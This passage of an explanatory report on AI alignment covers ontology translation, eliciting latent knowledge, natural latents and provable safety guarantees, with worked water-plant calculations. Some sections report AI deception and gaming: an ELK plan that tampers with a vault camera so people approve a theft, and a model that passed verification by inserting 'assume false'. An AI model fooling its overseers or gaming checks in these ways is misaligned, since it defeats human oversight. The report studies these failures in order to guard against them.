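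### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can define the goal in terms of atoms. If the agent later adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, the definition no longer refers to anything in the agent's model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

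A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfying because people want changes in the world, and an agent could get the right readings by interfering with whatever produces them.

His alternative is to carry the utility function from the old model to the new one. Both models have a finite set of hidden states, a table of transition probabilities for each action, and a table of the observations each state produces. A map φ assigns to each new state s a probability distribution over old states t, and the new utility is the average of the old ones:

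U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t), summed over all old states t

To find φ, a program also looks for a map from the old states back to the new ones, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. For example, the program can translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The models should also agree about observations. The program scores each mismatch with a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, then adjusts the maps to make the total small.

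De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four cells, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five cells. The best map from ten runs was:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
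| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The fifth cell gets utility 1 and the others get 0, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would want.

The same map works less well for other goals. If the programmer had told the agent to stand in the third of the four cells, the map would give utility 1 to the new fourth cell and about ½ to the new third cell. That is right if she wanted the agent one step from the right-hand wall and wrong if she wanted it two steps from the left-hand wall, but neither table records which she wanted.

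De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite models with the same sensors and actions, and it would take far too much computation for large ones. It could also miss a danger that the old model never represented. Suppose a new model of the water plant includes a state where lead gets into the water, and the plant has no lead sensor. In that state, the plant wears and produces readings just as it does in Working, so the map would translate the state as Working, and the old specification would accept it.

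### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the problem arises before any change of model. In *The Pointers Problem*, an essay from 2020, he argues that people mostly value latent variables, which are things a model infers instead of observing. The brain infers a tree from the light that reaches the eyes, and people infer one another's happiness in much the same way. But they want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and they care about strangers they will never meet. What they value is therefore a variable in their model of the world, rather than an observation or their own estimate, and the model may be wrong. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do for this person.

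Asking people what they want only partly helps. Suppose an AI system shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They will rank a world low if the pictures include news footage of mass graves, but they may not notice a genocide that never made the news. The system could conclude that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. It could describe its possible actions instead, but people can't foresee all the effects, and some actions may not fit into their models of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Watching what people do leaves gaps too, because the system can't learn how much a person values strangers from choices that never affect them.

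An AI system that tries to help may therefore predict badly if it plans with the human's model, but if it plans with a better one, the variables in the goal may be undefined. It needs to know what, if anything, each human variable refers to in the world, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem. He doubts that every variable refers to something but thinks many do. For example, even an alien could notice that trees are a recurring pattern and that examining one tree gives information about others.

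People write designations, such as "no water fit to drink leaves the plant" for "Failed", to try to supply these pointers by hand. An engineer knows how to apply this designation, but it doesn't spell out the human ideas about health that "fit to drink" depends on.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a case in which an AI system has the information people need but can't get out of it. The Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

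The case involves a vault that protects a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery that only an AI system can operate well. A trained predictor takes the camera images so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. A search procedure then looks for actions that people will like when they see the predicted video. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. People would approve this plan because the predicted video looks fine. But the predictor could only get the video right by taking the tampering into account, so information about the tampering is somewhere inside it.

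An obvious remedy is to train a second component, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, to read the predictor's internal computations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple cases whose answers they are sure of and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training.

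A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might record what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator looks up where the diamond is and picks the matching description. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and reports that. The two give the same answers in simple cases. But if the diamond is gone and the camera still shows it, then when asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If the people who label the training data make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

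More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them when a capable planner is searching for ways to fool every camera. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from ARC, still aims to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays from predictions in which it only appears to stay. The Scientist AI includes a partial answer, which depends on separating what people write from what is true.

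Christiano and colleagues simplify by assuming that both the predictor and the human reason with tidy networks of variables. They accept that real systems are messier, but see no reason why this would make honest reporting easier to train.

### Natural latents

Several observations suggest that human and machine concepts match fairly often. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before hearing the word. Researchers also find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and can often merge parts of separately trained networks. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee a match.

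They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. For the water supply, X₁ could be all the tap readings in the north of the town and X₂ all those in the south. A latent variable Λ is natural over the two parts if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the parts are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Anybody who knows Λ learns nothing more about the south from the northern readings.
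- **Redundancy.** Either part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The amount of chlorine in the water leaving the plant roughly qualifies, if both halves of the town get the same water. An engineer can estimate it from the taps in either half, and once she knows it, the remaining variation comes from local pipes. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are independent.

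The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that the latent variables in each of their models satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof starts from Bob's model, where the north and the south are connected only through his latent. The chlorine level can be computed from either side, so his latent must contain it, even if his model describes the water as thousands of reactions and has no entry called "chlorine". Conversely, Bob may use the raw northern readings as his latent, because someone who knows them learns nothing further about them from the south. Alice's latent must then satisfy the redundancy condition, which means it can be computed from the north alone and, by the same argument, from the south alone.

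Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theorem includes error terms. Let ε_med measure how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one part, both in bits. (One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.) Then:

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once Bob's is known. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses came up heads, and then repeats this with the same coin. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and on average leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The tosses are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the first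 majority to within about 0.12 bits. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

A looser definition, the *stochastic* natural latent, is easier to work with. It allows some uncertainty about the latent to remain after one part is known, provided the other part wouldn't reduce it. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* describes how to look for these latents in data, by finding three variables each of which mediates between the other two. But the translation guarantee needs the stricter kind, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that a strict latent exists wherever a stochastic one does. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* recounts that they thought they had a proof in 2025, until Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw. In August 2026, Lorell proved by computer a version in which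 the errors grow by at most a factor of 1,771, which others have since reduced to 96. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with errors of 0.01 bits guarantees a strict one with errors below about one bit, which is almost useless for a yes-or-no concept. The true factor may be closer to 2.

The theorem does not solve the problem of the vault. Let X₁ and X₂ be the feeds from two cameras that the thief has fooled. A natural latent over the feeds must be something that either feed reveals on its own, and both show a diamond. The result would be more useful if the parts were pieces of the physical world, such as different regions of the diamond, but then somebody would have to observe or infer those pieces. Requiring Alice and Bob to make the same predictions is also awkward when Bob is an AI system that people want because it predicts better. The theorem requires them to agree only about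 the parts in question, which seems reasonable for tap readings but less so for the long-term effects of a new chemical.

### Dogs, chairs and consent

Natural latents don't always exist. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for relying on examples like gases and dogs and rarely trying concepts like friendship or goodness. It proposes a list of test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

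Many concepts in a safety specification are among the easier ones to match. Dogs share their anatomy and much of their behaviour, so studying a few is enough to learn most of what is general about the species. Once those general facts are known, studying one dog adds little information about another. The same plausibly holds for pumps, bacteria and human bodies. A person's death leaves evidence in every organ. Even a very different model would probably contain, in some form, the concepts needed to specify that nobody dies of a waterborne disease.

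Chairs are a less clear case. A commenter on the list worried that rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. An AI system that models human bodies could still find this pattern, but it would have to consider what people can do with an object, not just its shape.

One commenter raised a more troubling example, about honesty. An ant trap makes ants think they are carrying food home when they are carrying poison, yet few people would call whoever set it dishonest, perhaps because people don't regard ants as agents they communicate with. The commenter worried that a superintelligent system might see humans the same way. Someone else replied that words such as "honesty", "pest" and "contamination" include a judgement of good or bad. For example, engineers at a water plant add chlorine, which doesn't occur in the river, but nobody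 calls it contamination.

The ordinary concepts of harm and consent probably fail the conditions. Whether an event harmed somebody depends on what would have happened otherwise, which leaves no trace. In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, it also depends on what counts as normal. As for consent, a resident who agrees to a medical trial signs the same form whether she understood it, misread it or feared losing her job. The difference may exist mostly in her mind, but to meet the redundancy condition it would have to show up in separate parts of the world.

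What people *call* consent is a better candidate. People make a great many judgements about it in courts and ordinary conversation, and one large batch of these would predict another well. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that latents are relative to an environment, and that language models have mostly observed human text instead of the physical world, so they may well learn this concept. That would help them draft a specification, but it is also what a human simulator needs, since the concept predicts the verdict people would give even when someone has fooled them.

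People can also learn the machine's concepts. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that existing human languages are inadequate for describing what models learn, and proposes new words. Engineers already learn new concepts this way, through terms like "turbidity". But a new word is most useful for prediction, and people would still have to work out whether they care about what it refers to.

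### Ruthenis's standalone world model

In 2023, Thane Ruthenis argued that capable AI systems would tend to develop a single world model with recognisable parts. Suppose a system plays chess against someone while arguing with them. The argument may distract the person from the game, and losing the game may change how they argue, so the system can't keep its knowledge of the two activities separate. A planner might also need any fact at any time, so all the facts should be in a format it can read. Ruthenis expected that the parts should also make sense to people if the world divides into natural abstractions.

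Current networks fit this only partly, as he acknowledged. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it talked about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) found that individual features inside language models typically respond to a single concept, but that each concept is spread over many features. Changing one feature often affected several concepts, even under idealised conditions. More capable systems may separate concepts more cleanly, but Ruthenis noted that the same world can be organised into several incompatible hierarchies of concepts. For example, someone who sorts people by ethnicity and then combines those groups into larger ones will never arrive at "mathematicians".

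In September 2025 Ruthenis proposed building the readable model directly. *Research Agenda* describes a symbolic world model that is not part of an agent and is powerful enough to help with problems such as intelligence enhancement or AI alignment. He wants reading it to be hard but familiar work, like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

Ruthenis's method is compression. The shortest program that reproduces a large and varied dataset shouldn't contain the same fact twice, so it should move whatever several things have in common into a higher-level variable. He would measure the program's length in a language that people can read, such as Python. Including a neural network would then make the program much longer, because it would have to list every parameter. If the best description of the universe uses alien concepts, the program has to define them,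 and he expects the shortest definitions to proceed in small steps that a reader can follow.

He splits the work into three problems:

1. *Abstraction-learning* means finding the high-level variable behind a given set of low-level ones, such as a person behind a collection of cells. He considered the theory well developed.
2. *"Truesight"* means recognising a known abstraction in new data, such as a moving pattern in a computer simulation that occupies different cells at each step. He had a conceptual account but no formal one.
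3. *Dataset-assembly* means cutting raw data into suitable samples. Learning abstractions requires recognising their instances, and recognising instances requires knowing the abstractions, so something has to break the circle. He had only preliminary ideas.

He optimistically guessed that all this would take three to five years.

A researcher familiar with program induction, the field of inferring programs from data, thought the agenda amounted to solving that whole field. Ruthenis replied that different tools can make a problem much easier. He gave the example of travelling at 120 km/h, which before cars would have seemed to require a revolution in horse-breeding. The researcher answered that program induction already uses neural methods and hierarchical representations, and asked what recent results would give Ruthenis an advantage. Ruthenis chose to answer in private, so the public case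 for his optimism is still thin.

A different objection rests on a theorem that Shane Legg proved in 2006, which implies that more powerful predictors have to be more complex. Ruthenis replied that a complex thing may still have parts that people can understand separately. Wikipedia, for instance, is too big for anyone to memorise but easy to navigate. His reply seems right, since the theorem concerns only total length, not organisation. But his compression argument has a similar gap, because a short definition doesn't make everything written with it readable. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, fit in a few lines of Python, and people have built working computers inside it, but nobody could read a program written as a million live and dead cells. Ruthenis expects some problems of this kind and hopes that practical adjustments will fix them.

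Others doubted that a model can do without an agent, because one could learn endlessly about even the wrinkles in shirts, and something has to decide what is worth knowing. Ruthenis would make that choice through the dataset and have human operators combine the model's concepts into new inventions. A commenter worried that an accurate model of the world has to model the agents in it, and that a simulated agent might find a way to influence the real world. Ruthenis called this one of the main failure modes. He hopes the model would describe agents abstractly instead of simulating them in detail, but his most direct remedy is to leave agents out of the data and model only biology or physics.

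This last remedy might be enough for medical research, but it is of little use for stating goals about society, because a model without agents has no residents to protect and nobody who could consent. Another risk is that somebody uses a powerful compression method to build a more capable agent. Ruthenis would share the sensitive parts only with people who understand the danger. A commenter noted that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic might have said much the same.

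### Recovering a model from an agent's behaviour

Perhaps nobody has to build the model, because capable agents already contain one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved a version of this. They consider an agent that takes a goal and the history so far and chooses an action. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach this state, then that one", or either-or combinations of sequences. The agent has to achieve every goal of up to n steps with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see all of them, and every state has to be reachable from every other. (The short program for the plant breaks this last condition, since a Failed plant stays Failed.)

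Under these assumptions, anybody who can query the agent can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, one goal might be that a Degraded plant fails in at most 10 of 100 trials, and the other that it fails in more than 10. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so moving the threshold until the agent switches goals gives an estimate of P.

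Suppose n is 101 and δ is 0.1. If the true probability is 10%, the estimate is within about 4.5 percentage points of it. If the true probability is 0.1%, the error can be as large as 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that agents don't need to learn rare transitions accurately. This is a problem for safety because many disasters are rare transitions.

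Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. However, they prove that the behaviour of an agent that cares only about the next step can reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

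Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models from capable agents and use them for safety. But extraction alone would not make a model legible. The method starts with a list of states and fills in the probabilities between them. In the experiments, this list had 20 entries and the result was a table of 2,000 numbers. For the real world, somebody would first have to choose the states, which is most of the work of finding an ontology. The theorem is also about recovering how the environment behaves, and Richens and colleagues say they did not aim to recover the model the agent itself uses. If the agent thinks about the plant in terms of biofilms and pressure waves, a table of probabilities between Working, Degraded and Failed won't reveal that.

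*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. The estimates get worse when agents randomise, because an agent can mix strategies without learning exactly which is best. If every state looks the same to the agent, we can't learn anything from its behaviour about how the states change. So extraction is least reliable when sensors can't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one, as in the vault.

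### Does a legible model only move the problem?

A sceptic could say that having people write the model down makes none of this easier. To write a good specification, people have to know every latent variable that matters, and identifying those variables is the hard part.

The vault example partly supports this objection. A legible model of the vault would have an entry called "diamond location", which people could look up without relying on a reporter. But if an AI system drafted the model, and had been trained to draft by having people approve its work, the entry might track only where the diamond appears to be. Reviewers would approve that entry just as they would one that tracks where the diamond is, because the two would match in every case they could check. The ambiguity between the translator and the simulator would therefore arise again when the model is drafted. AI systems can already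 write models as programs, and sensible variable names don't prevent this fault.

Omissions are worse because reviewers have no entry to object to. If nobody thought of lead, for example, it won't be in the specification. A natural latent would be easy to translate from one model to another, but the theory doesn't identify which latents people should care about. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, and no result in this area can be used to certify that it does.

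Moving the problem still has advantages. Dalrymple's architecture fixes the ontology before planning starts, so no agent has to reinterpret its goal halfway through a task. De Blanc regards agents with fixed ontologies as weak, but here people can revise the model between runs and translate the goal themselves. They can ask the programmer why she chose the third cell. A toxicologist who reads the plant's model can notice that it leaves out lead, but she would have little chance of noticing the same gap in a network's weights. People also need variables only for what a limited specification mentions or depends on, not for everything they value.

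How much a legible model helps depends on the goal. If the goal is to keep a town's water free of known poisons, the relevant variables are mostly physical, many experts know them, and different models are likely to share them, so a legible model turns the problem into a long but ordinary engineering review. If the goal depends on residents' consent, reviewers would find a variable clearly labelled "consent" and still disagree about what should count as consent.

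## What does a proof about an uncertain model establish?

In Dalrymple's scheme, people accept a plan because it comes with a certificate. The certificate proves a statement of this form: for every model in a stated set, the policy keeps the probability of a stated harm below a stated limit. With π for the policy, M for the set of models and δ for the limit, this is:

P(harm | π, m) ≤ δ for every model m in M

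People choose the harm, the limit and the set, and the proof takes them as given. The limit is not zero because, as Dalrymple explains in *A list of core AI safety problems*, nobody will know enough about the world to prove that no unlucky coincidence could cause a catastrophe, but a verifier can still bound the probability. The words "for every" make the statement stronger than a test result, since a system can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody tried.

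### Ranges of probabilities

With decades of records, engineers could estimate the chance that a Working plant becomes Degraded in a given week as a single number. For a plant with a new kind of filter, they might say only that the chance is between 1% and 3%. They could assign probabilities to the values in that range and work with the average. If their uncertainty is Knightian, they keep the whole range and make no claim about which values are more likely.

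A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, all of which the modellers treat as possible. For the Working plant, the set contains every distribution that gives Degraded a probability between 1% and 3% and Working the rest. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member, so the set includes the 2% distribution, which is an equal mixture of the 1% and 3% distributions.

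Writing as davidad in 2022, Dalrymple described credal sets as a way to combine ordinary probability with ranges. Listing possibilities without probabilities would not be enough, because a verifier that guarded against everything physically possible would reject every plan. For example, the random motion of heat could in principle wreck any pump.

A model that gives an exact probability for each next state, like the original program for the plant, is a Markov decision process. An *interval* Markov decision process replaces each exact probability with a lower bound L and an upper bound U:

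L(s, a, s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a) ≤ U(s, a, s′), where the probabilities of all next states s′ add up to 1

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that such bounds always produce a convex set, so the model has a credal set for each state and action. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the verifier's calculation as a game in which the agent picks an action, and then an adversary called "nature" picks the worst probabilities the bounds allow. The guarantee is what the agent can achieve against this adversary.

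### Three weeks at the water plant

Suppose the scheduler sends a crew whenever the plant is Degraded. In any week, a Working plant becomes Degraded with probability p, which lies between 0.01 and 0.03. A Degraded plant fails before the crew finishes with probability q, which lies between 0.05 and 0.10, and otherwise returns to Working. A Failed plant stays Failed.

A plant that is Working today can fail within three weeks in two ways. It can degrade in week one and fail in week two, with probability pq. Or it can get through week one, degrade in week two and fail in week three, with probability (1 − p)pq. The total is:

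pq + (1 − p)pq = pq(2 − p)

This rises with both p and q, so the extremes of the ranges give the best and worst cases.

| Case | p | q | Chance of failure within three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.000995 |
| Midpoints | 0.02 | 0.075 | 0.00297 |
| Worst | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00591 |

Let the town's limit be 0.005, or one in 200. Dalrymple and colleagues mention probabilistic computation tree logic as a language for such specifications. In that logic, the limit is:

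P≤0.005 [ ◇≤3 Failed ]

The symbol ◇≤3 means "at some point within three steps", and P≤0.005 means that what follows has a probability of at most 0.005. The same logic can express a requirement on repairs. From the Degraded state, P≥0.9 [ ◇≤1 Working ] requires at least a 90% chance that the plant works again within a week. This requirement is met for every q in the range.

The plant meets the limit of 0.005 at the midpoints. Averaging over the two ranges, with all values equally likely, also gives about 0.00297, so a verifier that averaged would accept the policy. But nobody can guarantee that the plant meets the limit, because it exceeds the limit in some models in the set. This shows that the engineers know too little about p and q to rule out a chance above the limit. It doesn't show that the plant is too dangerous, since the true chance might be 0.001.

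The answer depends heavily on the width of the ranges:

| Range for p | Range for q | Worst case | Can anyone guarantee 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 to 0.025 | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.00444 | Yes |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.00591 | No |
| 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.0195 | No |

The widest ranges are the most likely to contain the true values, so 0.0195 is the safest bound to rely on. But it is nearly four times the limit, so it can't show the town that the policy is acceptable. The narrowest ranges give the answer the manager wants, but if the true q is 0.10, the certificate does not apply to this plant. Engineers under pressure could keep narrowing the ranges until the policy passes, but narrowing them honestly requires collecting data.

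Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, measured how much data helps. In one of their tests, a controller has to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The chance of success they could guarantee for the same pendulum rose from 49% with 1,000 samples for each combination of state and action to 81% with 5,000 and 91% with 25,000. The guarantees carry 95% confidence, because an unlucky sample can produce ranges that miss the true probabilities. Data alone also never brings the upper bound on a transition's probability down to zero, because a transition that nobody has seen may just be rare.

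Ranges can also be too pessimistic, because they let each parameter take its worst value regardless of the others. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of a drone that the wind may push into an obstacle on its left or its right, but is unlikely to push into both. At the plant, suppose the engineers know that either the water is hard, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.08, or the pumps are old, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.10. The chance of failure is 0.00473 in the first case and 0.00396 in the second, and both meet the limit. But if the engineers record only a range for p and a range for q, the ranges also allow p = 0.03 with q = 0.10. The chance of failure is then 0.00591, and the policy again fails to meet the limit.

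So it helps to keep the two explanations separate, but doing so makes the calculation harder. According to Suilen and colleagues, computing a policy's worst case is tractable when the set is convex and nature's choices in different states are independent. When choices in one state constrain those in another, the problem is in general NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

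### Simple models of detailed ones

A filter's performance varies continuously, so a real plant has far more than three conditions. Suppose "Working" covers all filters that perform above 80% of their rating. A filter at 99% might have a 1% chance of dropping below 80% next week, and one at 81% might have a 3% chance. The three-state model treats both filters as "Working", but it can still be a sound abstraction if its range for p includes both 1% and 3%.

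The general condition, stated by Nazeri and colleagues, is that for every detailed state in a group and every action, the group's credal set must contain a distribution that gives the same chances of landing in each group as the detailed state does. Everything the detailed model can do then has a counterpart in the simple one, so a bound on the simple model's worst behaviour also covers the detailed model. The simple model may allow behaviour that the detailed one does not, such as a brand-new filter with a 3% risk every week, which makes the bound looser but still valid. A label must also be true of every detailed state in its group, so if some filters at 82% let bacteria through, the Working group cannot have the label "safe to drink".

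Their method assumes a known limit on how much a small change in the present state can change the next one, but it does not need the detailed model's equations. For each recorded transition, a program draws a box around every point that the other states in the group could have reached under the same random disturbance. If the box lies entirely inside a destination group, it counts towards the lower bound on the probability of reaching that group. If it only touches the group, it counts towards the upper bound. Large groups produce large boxes and therefore a wide gap between the bounds. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) looks for tighter bounds by using clusters of states.

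A region with forty plants would need models at several levels, covering the water in the pipes, the wear on a pump, the condition of a plant and the supply to households. Dalrymple wants AI systems to help formalise the relations between these levels, so that people can write a specification about households and trace it down to physics. If the pump model soundly abstracts the physics, and the plant model soundly abstracts the pump model, a bound proved for the plant model also holds for the physics. But each abstraction can widen the ranges. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for the programme she directs, describes a search for a common mathematical language that could combine differential equations, Markov processes and other kinds of model.

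Placing models side by side raises a different problem, which is whether their failures are independent. Suppose two plants back each other up, and each has at most a 0.00591 chance of failing within three weeks. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is at most 0.00591², or about 1 in 29,000. If one storm could stop both, the only safe bound is still 0.00591, or about 1 in 170. The verifier can use the smaller figure only if somebody has put independence into the model as an assumption.

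### Why people appear as sets of possibilities

The plant model assumes that a crew arrives whenever the plant is Degraded. If the crews go on strike, a Degraded plant that doesn't fail stays Degraded. It can then also fail by degrading in week one, surviving week two and failing in week three. The total chance of failure becomes pq(3 − p − q), which is 0.00861 at worst.

A modeller might estimate a 2% chance of a strike and take the weighted average, 0.00596. If the model instead lists both behaviours without probabilities, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, the bound is 0.00861.

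There are good reasons to prefer the larger number. We have no records of how crews behave when an AI system gives the orders, and the orders may affect their behaviour. A scheduler that books every overhaul for a public holiday makes a strike more likely, so an estimate from earlier years would be too low for this policy.

However, somebody has to decide what goes on the list. If it includes a crew member who wrecks the pumps, every policy has a worst-case failure probability of 1 and the verifier rejects them all. If it leaves sabotage out, the guarantee assumes that nobody commits it. The modellers could compromise by allowing sabotage with a probability of at most, say, one in 100,000 per week. They would have to defend that number, but critics could at least find it in the model and dispute it.

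### How long the guarantee lasts

So far, the true probabilities have always lain somewhere in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for the case where the model may be wrong. Suppose that at each step, given that the model has been right so far, it is wrong with probability at most e. It is then right at step one with probability at least 1 − e, right at steps one and two with probability at least (1 − e)², and right through all n steps with probability at least:

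(1 − e)ⁿ

If a proof shows that the policy always meets the specification in the model, the policy meets it in the real world with at least this probability. With e = 0.001, this bound is about 0.90 over 100 steps and 0.37 over 1,000. To keep the bound at 0.99 over 1,000 steps, e would have to be about 0.00001.

When a proof leaves some risk of failure even within the model, the probability of success it guarantees is multiplied by the probability that the model is right. In the model, the plant avoids failure for three weeks with probability at least 0.99409. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong each week, the real probability is at least 0.99409 × 0.999³, or about 0.9911. The upper bound on the probability of failure rises from 0.59% to 0.89%, although the policy and the proof are the same.

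This calculation can overstate the risk, because the model can be wrong at some step without anything bad happening. It can also understate the risk if the value used for e is too low. Engineers might estimate e from past predictions, but a planner that searches widely may choose unusual situations in which the model is wrong more often. The guarantee is also stronger for shorter plans, which is another reason for Dalrymple's shutdown timer. A plan with one step per week has 52 steps if it runs for a year and more than 1,000 if it runs for two decades.

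### Certificates

Anyone can check pq(2 − p) by hand. For a model with a million states, people depend on a program called a model checker, which may itself be faulty. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in other people's software. Their remedy is for the model checker to produce evidence that a much simpler program can check. For the plant, the evidence could be a table of upper limits on the chance of failure:

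| Weeks left | Working | Degraded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.00591 | 0.1027 | 1 |

The checker uses the row above each entry to compute a worst case, and rejects the table if the worst case exceeds the entry, regardless of who filled in the numbers or how. For a Working plant with three weeks left, the worst case is 0.97 × 0.003 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.00591, which does not exceed the entry. If the 0.003 in the table were 0.001, the checker would compute 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003 for that entry and reject the table, because 0.003 exceeds 0.001.

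The table is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected value never rises as the system runs. It starts at 0.00591, is never negative, and equals 1 once the plant has failed. Its expected value at the end is therefore at least the chance of failure, and since that expected value can't exceed the starting value, the chance of failure is at most 0.00591.

Chatterjee and colleagues use a similar idea for models with exact probabilities and no time limit. They proved their method sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and used it to certify the reference results of a standard set of benchmarks. Guaranteeing that the goal is eventually reached takes more evidence, because the entries could justify one another circularly. For example, state A could count as sure to reach the goal only because it leads to B, and B only because it leads to A. Their certificates prevent this by adding a limit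 on each state's distance from the goal.

Engineers use *barrier functions* for quantities that change continuously. Suppose the water in the town's storage tank must never fall below one metre. Engineers can prove this without simulating every possible day by showing that the tank starts above that level and that, at exactly one metre, the pumps deliver at least as much as the town can draw. More generally, a barrier function assigns a number to every state. The number is negative at the start and positive in every unsafe state, and it can never rise through zero as the system changes.

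Some systems are too complicated for anyone to write a barrier function or supermartingale by hand, so Ammann hopes to train neural networks to serve as these functions. The checker still has to confirm that the required inequalities hold for every state, including those that never appeared in training.

Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower levels consist of testing, Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. For formal proofs they consider Level 9 sufficient, because people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code, so Dalrymple can leave the search to an untrusted AI system.

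In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) tested this arrangement on software verification. AI agents wrote every theory, proof and line of code. Philipp assumed that any of them might cheat, because in an earlier project a model had learned to pass verification by inserting "assume false", from which any conclusion follows. An answer from a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, counted only if a verified checker accepted its certificate. The project found faults in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. In deliberate attacks, the verified checkers accepted nothing false, but the tools that enforced the rules around them failed in six places, which Philipp then fixed.

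In one test, an early version of a checker had its "accept" and "reject" exits swapped. It still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The project has since extended verification to that step. Philipp warns that the system can protect a specification from tampering but can't establish that the specification is the right one.

### Proofs became much cheaper in 2026

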